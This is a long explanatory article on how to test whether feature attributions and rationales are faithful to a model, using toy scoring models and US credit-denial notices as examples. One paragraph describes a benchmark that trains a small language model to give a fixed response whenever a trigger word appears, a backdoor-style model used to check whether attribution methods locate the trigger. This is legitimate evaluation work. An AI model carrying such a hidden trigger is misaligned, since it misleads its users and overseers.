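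Developers can also mix existing explanations to get a better score. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) computes the weighted average of several attributions that minimises infidelity for a given prediction. In the example, mixing two parts Shapley values with one part gradients gives (2, 3, 2) and lowers the infidelity to 0.86. Decker and colleagues prove that the infidelity of such a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the infidelities of the attributions in it. This is useful for building explanations, but Chen and colleagues' caution about scoring a method on what it was built to optimise applies to the mixture's infidelity.

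Some testers check only whether the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. That difference is 6 here, so the Shapley values, which total 6, pass, and the gradients, which total 9, fail. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to add up to the difference pass this test trivially, so it can't help an analyst choose between two versions of SHAP.

### Testing rationales and rankings

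A rationale has no numbers to compare with the drops, so a tester can check only whether it lists the right features. The same checks work for an attribution if the tester takes its k highest-ranked features as the rationale. In the table, R is the rationale and x′ is the input with random noise added to some of its features.

| Metric | Formula | What a good result means | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
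| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without R) | The model needed the listed features | Higher |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(R alone) | The listed features nearly support the score by themselves | Lower |
| Deletion curve | Area under the score as features leave in ranked order | The first features to go lower the score quickly | Lower |
| Insertion curve | Area under the score as features return in ranked order | The first features to return raise the score quickly | Higher |
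| PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Average absolute difference between f(x) and f(x′), with noise in the top k features | Small changes to the top features matter | Higher |
| PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | The same average, with noise in all the other features | Small changes to the rest don't matter | Lower |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark. Suppose a rationale for the three-feature model may list only one feature. Feature b is better than a on comprehensiveness, because removing b lowers the score by 4, while removing a lowers it by 2. But a is better on sufficiency, because keeping only a lowers the score by 4, to 2, while keeping only b lowers it by 5, to 1. The rankings differ because b and c share a term, which is lost both when b is removed and when b is kept alone, since that removes c.

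With two features, comprehensiveness and sufficiency also favour different methods. The Shapley values rank b and a highest, while the gradients rank b and c highest. Removing b and a causes a drop of 6 points, compared with 4 for b and c, so the Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only b and c causes a drop of 2 points, compared with 3 for b and a, so the gradients do better on sufficiency.

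These results also depend on how many features the rationale may list, and an attribution often has no obvious cutoff between important and unimportant features. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words).

Comprehensiveness also has more than one formula. DeYoung and colleagues keep the sign of the change in probability, but Subhash and colleagues print the formula as an absolute difference. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, count negative values as 0 and then rescale the result. If removing a rationale raises the predicted class's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the three versions give −0.2, 0.2 and 0 before any rescaling. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which version each used.

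Deletion and insertion curves remove the need to choose a single cut-off. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them in 2018 for saliency maps, where the tester removes or restores pixels in batches, starting with the highest-ranked. A smaller area under the curve is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion. In the three-feature model, the Shapley order is b, a, c, and the scores during deletion are 6, 2, 0 and 0. The gradient order is b, c, a, and the scores are 6, 2, 2 and 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points, the areas are 1.67 and 2.33, so the Shapley order does better. During insertion, the scores are 0, 1, 3 and 6 for the Shapley order and 0, 1, 4 and 6 for the gradient order. The areas are 2.33 and 2.67, so the gradient order does better. A closely related metric, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops in score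 during deletion instead of the remaining scores.

PGI and PGU come from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods published by Agarwal and colleagues in 2022. OpenXAI adds random noise to continuous features instead of replacing them, and reports the area under the curve of results as k varies. For the three-feature model with k = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, PGI is 0.32 when b is listed and 0.16 when a is listed. PGU is 0.29 for b and 0.40 for a, so b does better on both measures, although a did better on sufficiency. The noise leaves c close to 1, so the shared term remains and b keeps nearly all its influence. PGU therefore measures the effect of small errors in the unlisted features, which may be very different from the effect of losing them.

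PGI uses absolute differences, so it also treats rises and falls in the model's prediction alike. A list of reasons for a denial could have a high PGI because it includes an entry that counted strongly in the applicant's favour. A metric that keeps the sign is safer for such a list.

### The choice of baseline value

Most of these tests replace features with baseline values, and the choice of values can reverse a result. In the three-feature model, a was the better one-feature rationale on sufficiency because c's baseline value was 0. If the tester uses a baseline of 1 for c instead, perhaps because most real inputs have c = 1, keeping b alone loses only 2 points, while keeping a alone still loses 4. Feature b does better whenever c's baseline value is above one-third.

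The choice of baseline matters even for the bank's scoring rule, which has no shared term. Income ranked first by Shapley value when the baseline was the average applicant, but debts ranked first when it was the average approved applicant. The best one-entry rationale changes in the same way. An explanation calculated with one baseline and tested with the other may therefore look unfaithful even though it is exactly right for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two attribution methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices.

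Common baselines include zeros, the population average, a sample of real training cases and a blurred copy of the image. Researchers may report tests side by side even when the tests use different baselines. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test sets pixels to zero, while their insertion test starts from a blurred image. A method could therefore do well on one and badly on the other partly because of how the model responds to blur.

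The purpose of an explanation sometimes narrows the choice of baseline. US lenders must send a rejected applicant a notice with the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules does not require a particular method for choosing these reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues (2022), at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a Shapley-based procedure that allows several baselines, and illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the loan rather than approved it. A comparison with an applicant far above the threshold may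 point to differences that did not affect whether this person qualified.

A tester can also search, without a baseline, for the smallest change to the listed features that reverses the decision. Subhash and colleagues describe a metric of this kind by Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in which a smaller change means a better explanation. If the three-feature model approves at a score of 4 or more, reducing b by slightly more than 0.5 turns the approval into a denial, while a must be reduced by more than 1. This makes b the better one-feature rationale, but the result depends on the unit for each feature, much as the choice of the "smallest" counterfactual does.

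### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features also creates inputs that would never occur. An applicant with no income may still have a large mortgage, a photograph may have a grey square where a dog's head was, and a sentence may lack its verb. Training does little to prepare a model for such inputs. As Sarpong and Commey report, Hooker and colleagues (2019) argued that the score may therefore drop because the altered input is strange, not because the removed features were important.

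Suppose that in the three-feature model's training data, b and c were always both 0 or both 1, as two records of the same fact might be. The formulas 2a + b + 3bc, 2a + 4b and 2a + 4c then give identical scores for every training case, and no amount of such data could distinguish them. But when b and c are both 1, removing b alone lowers the score by 4 points under the first two formulas and leaves it unchanged under the third. The test correctly shows what each model does when b is 0 and c is 1. This difference matters only if the model will ever be given such a case. It might matter a great deal to the bank's analyst, because an outdated entry in a file can produce this mismatch.

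Zhao and Aletras doubt that a model processes a sentence with missing words in the same way as the full sentence, so its response to the incomplete sentence may be misleading about how it reasons on the full one. Sufficiency tests are the most exposed to this problem because they can leave the model with very little text, only 1% of the tokens at DeYoung and colleagues' shortest setting.

### Realistic replacements

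One reply is to use only replacement values that plausibly occur with the remaining features, as one version of the Shapley calculation does. The tester averages the model's score over cases that share the retained values, instead of putting in a fixed value. When b and c always match, removing b while keeping c = 1 means filling in b = 1 again, so the score doesn't drop. Removing both means averaging over all cases. If half of them have both features, the average score is 4, a drop of 2.

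All the altered inputs are now realistic, but the test gives the same results for 2a + 4b as for 2a + 4c. If applicants' ages are closely linked to the length of their credit history, an auditor might not be able to tell from the test whether a model uses age or only credit history length. Fixed replacements can distinguish such models, but they make the inputs unnatural. The analyst has to decide whether to examine the model's formula or its behaviour on the cases it will be used on.

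Realistic values are also hard to obtain. With many features, few or no real cases share all the retained values, so the tester has to estimate plausible values for the missing ones. For images, a generative model can fill in the missing region. Chang and colleagues did this in an explanation method called FIDO-CA, and a faithfulness test can do the same. The result then also depends on the generator, which might put a removed object back because the surroundings suggest it.

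Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered inputs altogether. They look at real cases and measure how often the model gives the same output when the same explanation applies. They use two measures, and higher is better for both:

- Consistency is the probability that another case *with the same explanation* gets the same output.
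- Sufficiency is the probability that another case *to which the explanation applies* gets the same output, even if the method gave that case a different explanation.

This sufficiency is different from DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name. Suppose again that the three-feature model approves at 4 or more, and that all eight combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common. The explanation "b is present" applies to four combinations, and the model approves two of them, so its sufficiency is 0.5. The sufficiency of "a is present" is 0.25. If b and c always match and the remaining four combinations are equally common, these values rise to 1 and 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues stress this dependence on the data, and suggest that testers may have to measure faithfulness again for each new use of a system. For example, an explanation of an animal classifier may be good enough in North America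 but not in Australia if the explanation ignores marsupials.

They also prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because two cases with the same attributions must have the same total score. This result follows from the arithmetic, so it would hold even if SHAP divided the score among the features in a way that made no sense. Gradients alone don't guarantee consistency. Under the bank's scoring rule, every applicant has the same gradients, so their consistency is just the chance that two random applicants get the same decision. Measuring consistency from data also requires cases that share an explanation, and the analyst will have few to compare if nearly every applicant gets a unique list of numbers. The approach therefore suits rules and short rationales better than detailed attributions.

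### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own reply was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the features of every input in the dataset.
2. Mask the top k% of each input's features.
3. Train a fresh model on the masked data and measure its accuracy on test data.
4. Do the same with k% of the features masked at random.
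5. Compare the two accuracies. A good method should produce a substantially larger loss of accuracy than random masking.

Because the model is trained on masked inputs, they no longer fall outside its training distribution. A companion test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), keeps only the k% of input features ranked most important, so a good method should preserve more accuracy than random selection.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the original model uses the formula 2a + 4b, and an explanation correctly ranks b first. ROAR masks b, but the new model can learn to use c, which always equals b, and be just as accurate. Random masking will sometimes remove a, which has no substitute, and reduce accuracy more. The correct explanation would therefore score worse than a random one. ROAR measures how much information about the outcome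 is lost when features are masked, but the original model may have used only some of the available information. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model, while the eight metrics they cover keep the model fixed.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If a saliency map traces the outline of a bird, masking its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new model may learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high even though the map found the right region.

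ROAR also yields one result for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation given for a particular denial is accurate. It requires a lot of computation too, because comparing five methods at four masking levels takes at least 24 training runs, including those for the random masks. For these reasons, it is better suited to researchers comparing methods on a benchmark than to a bank that must account for the model it actually uses.

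### Softer removal and more explicit tests

Another way to address the problem of unnatural inputs is to remove features only partly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and Zhao and Aletras randomly set some of these numbers to zero. In their soft version of comprehensiveness, a token with an importance of 0.8 loses each number with probability 0.8. In soft sufficiency, it keeps each number with that probability. Every token contributes according to its attribution, so the tester doesn't have to choose a length for the rationale. The ordinary versions give two attributions the same result if both pick the same top tokens, even if they weight those tokens differently.

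Zhao and Aletras tested this on four text datasets with five attribution methods, counting how often each metric rated a method's explanation above a randomly generated one. With the soft versions of the metrics, the proportion rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, so even these versions rated the real explanation higher only about half the time. A partly erased list of numbers also may not correspond to any actual word, so the altered inputs may still be unlike anything in the training data.

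Other improvements concern the settings of a test, which many reports leave unstated. Shanklin and colleagues describe work by Azzolin and colleagues (2025) on graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness metrics with adjustable parameters and recommend choosing the parameter values to suit the task. DeepFaith, by Guo and colleagues (2025), combines ten metrics in one framework and uses it to train a system that produces explanations. Good results on those metrics would then partly reflect the training objective, as with Decker and colleagues' mixtures. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind each result.

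Shanklin and colleagues' framework can serve the same purpose for a faithfulness test. The bank's analyst could specify that each comparison replaces the entries listed in an explanation with the average values of applicants just above the approval threshold. The analyst would measure how much the model's score rises, counting a fall as negative, and average the results over several hundred past denials. Someone who objected to the baseline or the averaging could change that one setting, rerun the test, and see whether the same explanation method still ranked first.

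## Which measure of faithfulness suits a given use?

Even if the bank's analyst records every setting of a faithfulness test, a colleague may prefer a different metric. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two should first agree on what the explanation claims about the model in the context where people will use it. They can then pick the test that checks that claim, which may vary with the use.

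### Three choices in every test

A faithfulness test depends on which inputs it alters, which response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Changing any one of these produces a new metric. For example, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve both count a falling score in the explanation's favour, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while the area over the perturbation curve covers a series of increasingly large sets.

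Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight metrics they rewrite into three groups:

- Correspondence tests treat the attributions as predictions. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation belong here.
- Dependence tests disturb the features that the explanation lists and look for a large effect. Examples are comprehensiveness, the area over the perturbation curve and PGI.
- Tests of retained support keep the listed features and disturb the others. The score should stay high (sufficiency and the insertion curve) or barely move (PGU).

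An explanation can rank first in one group and last in another. Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features that gives the input a score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
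|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one metric. The attribution in the top row gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it ranks highest produce only 1 point out of 20 on their own. The metrics disagree even though the model is fairly ordinary, in that removing a feature never raises its score.

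### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues blame the requirement itself, which they consider incomplete. Nobody can check an explanation's accuracy without knowing what it claims, and the usual formats don't specify this. Highlighting two sentences in an applicant's letter might mean that the model needed those sentences, or that they would have been enough without the rest. A feature attribution could be a set of exact amounts, a ranking, or only a way to identify the top few entries. The requirement to "be true to the model" doesn't specify which of these the reader should assume, which alternatives the claim covers, or how strictly it must hold. In a 2021 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed judging an explanation by the chain of causes that people take it to describe.

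One rival reading is that researchers disagree about what faithfulness means, as people do about fairness or privacy. Some might require the model's internal computation to run through whatever the explanation describes, while others might be satisfied if removing the listed features lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, because each one checks the explanation against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But they only admit metrics that work this way into their framework, so agreement among the eight doesn't show that the wider field agrees. A developer who wants to repair one component inside a network may well need the stricter standard, which concerns internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to this family of metrics, and they accept that disagreements can have more than one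 source.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics define different quantities, so they would disagree even if testers computed each one perfectly. The four-feature example supports this, since it involves no sampling or estimation. The alternative explanation is that some metrics are worse instruments, like a faulty thermometer that disagrees with another in the same room. In that case, a series of checks should reveal which metrics are wrong.

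Results can also differ because of measurement error. If two testers agree to fill in missing image regions with realistic content but use different generative models, they are measuring the same quantity with two instruments, and one may be better. Changing the baseline value may change the question, or the new value may just be a poor stand-in for the intended one. The analyst can usually tell which by considering whether the results would still differ with unlimited data and computing power. If they would, further checks on the metrics won't resolve the disagreement, and the analyst has to decide which question matters for the task.

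### What a US credit denial must explain

Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on adverse action notices, which US lenders send to people they turn down for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to state the principal reasons for the denial or tell applicants that they can ask for them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Interp 9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The number of reasons isn't fixed, although the Bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the trade association America's Credit Unions quotes a further restriction that a lender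 can't just report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders that use a scoring system may list only factors the system scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason.

These rules narrow the choice of test. The CFPB's sample notice has a section for "Principal Reason(s)", and the rules don't require lenders to put amounts beside them. The lender therefore needs to show that the factors it names counted against the applicant in the model that made the decision, but not that each attribution is exactly the right size.

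The purposes of the notice matter too. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues cite, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That works only if lenders can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one. Notices are also meant to educate applicants so they can correct errors in their records or improve a later application. In 2022, the CFPB said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the statute and the official interpretation were unaffected.

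### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how a lender could select reasons from a model that predicts the probability of default. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent.

The lender chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve, then compares the two applicants' log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default). Shapley values divide the difference among the factors, using the reference applicant's values as the baseline. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

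Nair and colleagues recommend merging closely related features before dividing the difference among them. They illustrate this with simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers, including a denied applicant with several overdue accounts. When every feature is separate, two measures of overdue debt have the largest shares (31% and 29%), followed by the age of the applicant's credit history (27%). A notice with two reasons would therefore list overdue debt twice. When the overdue measures are merged, they account for 76% of the difference, and credit history comes second at 30%. These two shares add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.

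### Choosing the reference applicant

The reference applicant in this illustration, at the 75th percentile on every predictor, has a predicted default probability of 1.6%. Another denied applicant, at 29.4%, narrowly misses the 25% cut-off for approval. In log-odds, this person is 3.24 above the reference applicant but only 0.22 above the cut-off. About 93% of the difference that the Shapley values divide up therefore lies below the cut-off, where it reflects how an approved applicant differs from an excellent one.

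Shanklin and colleagues therefore want a reference near the approval boundary, because it ties the reasons to the standard the applicant failed to meet. The official interpretation permits such a reference but doesn't require it, since only one of its two example methods uses people close to the passing score.

Nair and colleagues see drawbacks in using the closest point on the boundary as the reference. The lender estimates the boundary from data, so its exact position is uncertain. Each applicant would also have a different reference, which may be hard to justify to many customers at once.

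More than one reference can lie near the boundary. The bank's applicant would only just qualify with either an income of £45,000 or debts of £2,500. The entire shortfall is attributed to income if the reference applicant differs only in earning £45,000, and to debts if the reference applicant differs only in owing £2,500.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation with a more realistic model. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency was the leading factor when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. They then limited the sample to people whose delinquency histories were more similar to the applicant's. This group used 27% of their credit on average, and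 revolving credit became the leading factor, although the applicant and the model were unchanged. A lender should therefore decide in advance how to choose the narrowly passing applicants it compares against, and check how often the leading reasons change under other reasonable rules.

### When factors only count together

Even with a suitable reference, the lender must decide how to treat factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a denied applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

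| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons based on Shapley shares would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would reduce the log-odds by more. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

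Shapley values don't count the same effect twice. The shares add up to 9.5, the full difference from the reference applicant, while the effects of the single corrections add up to 13.5. This is a good reason to rank by Shapley share if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for most of the difference, but Regulation B doesn't define the term that way. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors that matter, the effect of correcting a factor seems more relevant.

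However, Shanklin and colleagues show that correcting one factor at a time can't be the general rule. Suppose the model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this measure gives neither factor any credit, even though together they cause the whole penalty. Shapley values would divide the penalty equally between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose is a reason against using the Shapley ranking in some cases, but doesn't determine what rule should replace it.

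One compromise is to measure what happens when all the listed factors are corrected together, as comprehensiveness does. In the example with four problems, the best pair is delinquency plus either credit history or utilisation, which lowers the log-odds by 7. Delinquency and inquiries lower it by only 5.5. If the 4 points were instead an either-or penalty, the best pair would be delinquency and inquiries, because correcting both halves of the penalty would lower the log-odds by only 4. The measure handles both cases sensibly, but it doesn't entirely solve the original problem, because credit history and utilisation are tied. A notice with two reasons would mention only one of them, and the mistake might be in the other. Listing four reasons would cover everything here, but most credit models have more than four factors.

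Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar pattern when they measured how much an entry adds to a lender's knowledge of default risk once the lender has seen the rest of the file. For example, if the risk is 10% based on the rest of the file and 20% once the applicant's revolving credit is included, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. If a delinquency is recorded twice, neither record adds anything, because the other already contains the information. When two entries are informative only as a pair, the measure assigns the whole effect to each. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this quantity isn't an adverse action reason, since it describes how borrowers behave rather than how the model scored this applicant. An officer who wants to know whether an entry is a real sign of risk needs data on defaults, which no faithfulness test can provide.

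### What attributions can't reveal

Applicants may also read an attribution as advice, assuming that earning more would help if income has a large negative share. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail completely for a large class of methods.

The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

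Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant earning £30,000 a score of 35. The baseline is someone earning £40,000, who scores 45 under both models, so income must have an attribution of −10 in each. Between £25,000 and £35,000, though, the score rises by one point for every extra £1,000 under one model and falls by one point under the other. Both scores then rise in a straight line to 45 at £40,000. A small pay rise would therefore help the applicant under one model and hurt them under the other, even though the attribution is the same.

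Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this with two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes some cases outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple function made of two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

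Under these assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution. A user might apply a rule to the attribution to decide whether the model has a particular behaviour. The rule's sensitivity is how reliably it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how reliably it reports that the behaviour is absent when it is, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin flip achieves.

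Feature attributions can mislead users in two common tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result, but a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the score. In the search for spurious features, the user wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, but an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

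Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, since a result about the least favourable model may seem too pessimistic for a credit model that nobody designed to mislead its users. For one family of very simple curves, the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of recourse and spurious features. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is less relevant to heat maps in practice, because the tests concerned individual pixels and a radiologist looks at whole regions.

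Despite the theorems, attributions reveal the direction of an effect if the model is linear, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A lender can also know the direction of an effect before calculating anything if it uses a network like the one Nair and colleagues trained, in which more overdue accounts can never lower the predicted risk. The theorems also don't undermine the use of Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk between a denied applicant and a reference applicant, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting shares as predictions about what would happen if the applicant changed something.

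For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. This requires some limit on how steeply the score can change. Suppose the score can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 in the score when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random checks of a single feature would detect such a change 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises quickly as more features change together, and reaching 90% with ten features takes about 20,000 runs.

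### Matching the test to the use

The altered inputs have to suit the claim as well. In Chen and colleagues' tennis example, the developer suspects that the model relies on players to detect rackets. Rackets and players often appear together, so the developer can erase the player from many photographs and check whether the model still detects the racket. Chen and colleagues treat it as a separate problem when the model may rely on an object that rarely appears with a racket, because there are few photographs of the two together to test.

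In the table below, each test assumes that the analyst has already chosen a baseline or set of realistic replacements to suit the use.

| Use | What the explanation claims | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer checks whether a denial rests on an outdated entry | This entry lowered the score | Dependence: replace the entry with plausible current values and measure the signed change, including whether the decision reverses |
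| A US lender states its reasons for a denial | These factors separate the applicant from approval | Dependence: replace the listed factors, separately and together, with values from applicants who narrowly passed |
| An officer reads the number of points beside each entry | Each entry accounts for this many points | Correspondence: infidelity, with the same baseline as the explanation |
| An analyst decides which entries to investigate first | Entries higher on the list matter more | Dependence: a deletion curve, or the area over the perturbation curve |
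| A clinician looks at one marked region of a scan | This region is enough to produce the alert | Retained support: keep the region, fill in the rest realistically and check that the score stays high |
| A developer looks for a shortcut in an image model | The model relies on the lettering in the corner | Dependence: cover the lettering and compare the effect with covering other regions of the same size |
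| An auditor checks that a model ignores a feature | Changing this feature has no material effect | Direct runs of the model across the feature's realistic range, for many applicants |
| An applicant wants to know what to change | This change would improve the result | Direct runs of the model on changes that the applicant could actually make |

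## How can the measures themselves be checked?

Even a test that suits the use can give untrustworthy scores. Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, so the analyst can't check a metric's scores against it. Instead, researchers build models simple enough for the right explanation to be known, scramble a model's weights to see whether its explanations change, check whether a metric scores real explanations above random ones, and measure how consistently the metric ranks explanation methods from one input to the next.

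### Models with known answers

The bank's scoring rule is known, so the analyst can work out the correct explanation. Compared with the average applicant, our applicant loses 10 points for income and 8 for debts, so SHAP should return those numbers if it uses that baseline. The analyst can also check a metric by using it to score the correct list and a corrupted copy with the two numbers swapped. Suppose the metric replaces the applicant's value for the top-ranked entry and records how much the bank's score rises. With the average applicant's values as replacements, the correct list scores 10 and the corrupted list 8. With the average approved applicant's values, the corrupted list scores higher, 14 to 12, because the metric and the explanation now use different baselines.

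*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to neural networks with hand-set weights. Each network has one kind of behaviour that an explanation method might handle badly, such as one feature cancelling another's effect. Each network comes with artificial data and, in most cases, an answer key. The table gives the average squared error against the key, so 0 is perfect. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline input back through the network's layers. Shapley sampling averages each feature's credit over random orderings of the features, and KernelSHAP estimates the same values by fitting a weighted linear model.

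| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built network | Cancelling features, trained network | Interacting features, hand-built network | "Either-or" rule, hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature value × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
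| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method did well on a simple weighted sum, but no single method was best on everything else. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its reliance on a linear model. However, Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP and the exact Shapley calculation give the same quantity in expectation, so the cause may instead be too few samples. Lee and colleagues derive the answer keys by setting features to a baseline value, usually 0. Shapley values split the credit for an interaction among the features involved, so they are marked wrong against a key that credits only one of those features. This may be why Shapley sampling does worse than the gradient methods on interacting features.

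The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library of explanation methods. In one hand-built network, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should give them no credit, but Captum's default version had an average error of 62.9. The error fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues explained the class scores instead of the probabilities computed from them and added a correction that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. An analyst explaining the bank's own model might have mistaken such a fault for odd behaviour by the model.

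*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations for expected patterns rather than exact values. In one test, the model predicts 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method passes if it gives the two symptoms equal importance. In another, a cough adds 10 points by itself, so the method should rank it above fever. The paper leaves out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be right. In the three-feature model from earlier, for example, Shapley values and gradients disagree about whether a or c comes second, but both put b first, so a test that checks only whether b comes first is fair to both.

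Belaid and colleagues ran more than 16 methods on 22 tests, and no method passed them all. The median method failed 17.6% of the tests that applied to it and partly failed another 38.7%. Half of the methods had overall scores between 0.70 and 0.85, yet the average gap between a method's best and worst category was 72 percentage points. A method with a good overall score can therefore still do badly in the category that matters for a given task. Belaid and colleagues ran each test once with default settings, to imitate an inexperienced user, so some failures may be due to chance or poor settings.

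### Do the results carry over to real models?

Lee and colleagues accept that a method's performance on hand-built networks may not predict its performance on real ones, and their results support this concern. Shapley sampling had less than a third of the error of integrated gradients on the hand-built network with cancelling features, but the two methods were about equal on an ordinary network trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, which leaves fewer gradients at zero. The trained network also made prediction errors, so it may not have followed the rule behind the answer key.

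The change was larger with language models. They trained a small model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. In a version that obeyed the trigger very reliably but had lost more of its other abilities, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.0 and Shapley sampling scored 0.67. In the less specialised version, these scores fell to 0.08 and 0.06. The methods may have failed, or that model may really have depended on other words as well. The benchmark can't distinguish the two, because the correct attribution is known only to the extent that training made the model rely on the trigger.

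The bank can reduce this problem by making the artificial case more like its own. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant domain. The analyst could invent several thousand loan files, decide what causes default in them, and train the bank's usual type of model on the result.

### Features that have nothing to do with the outcome

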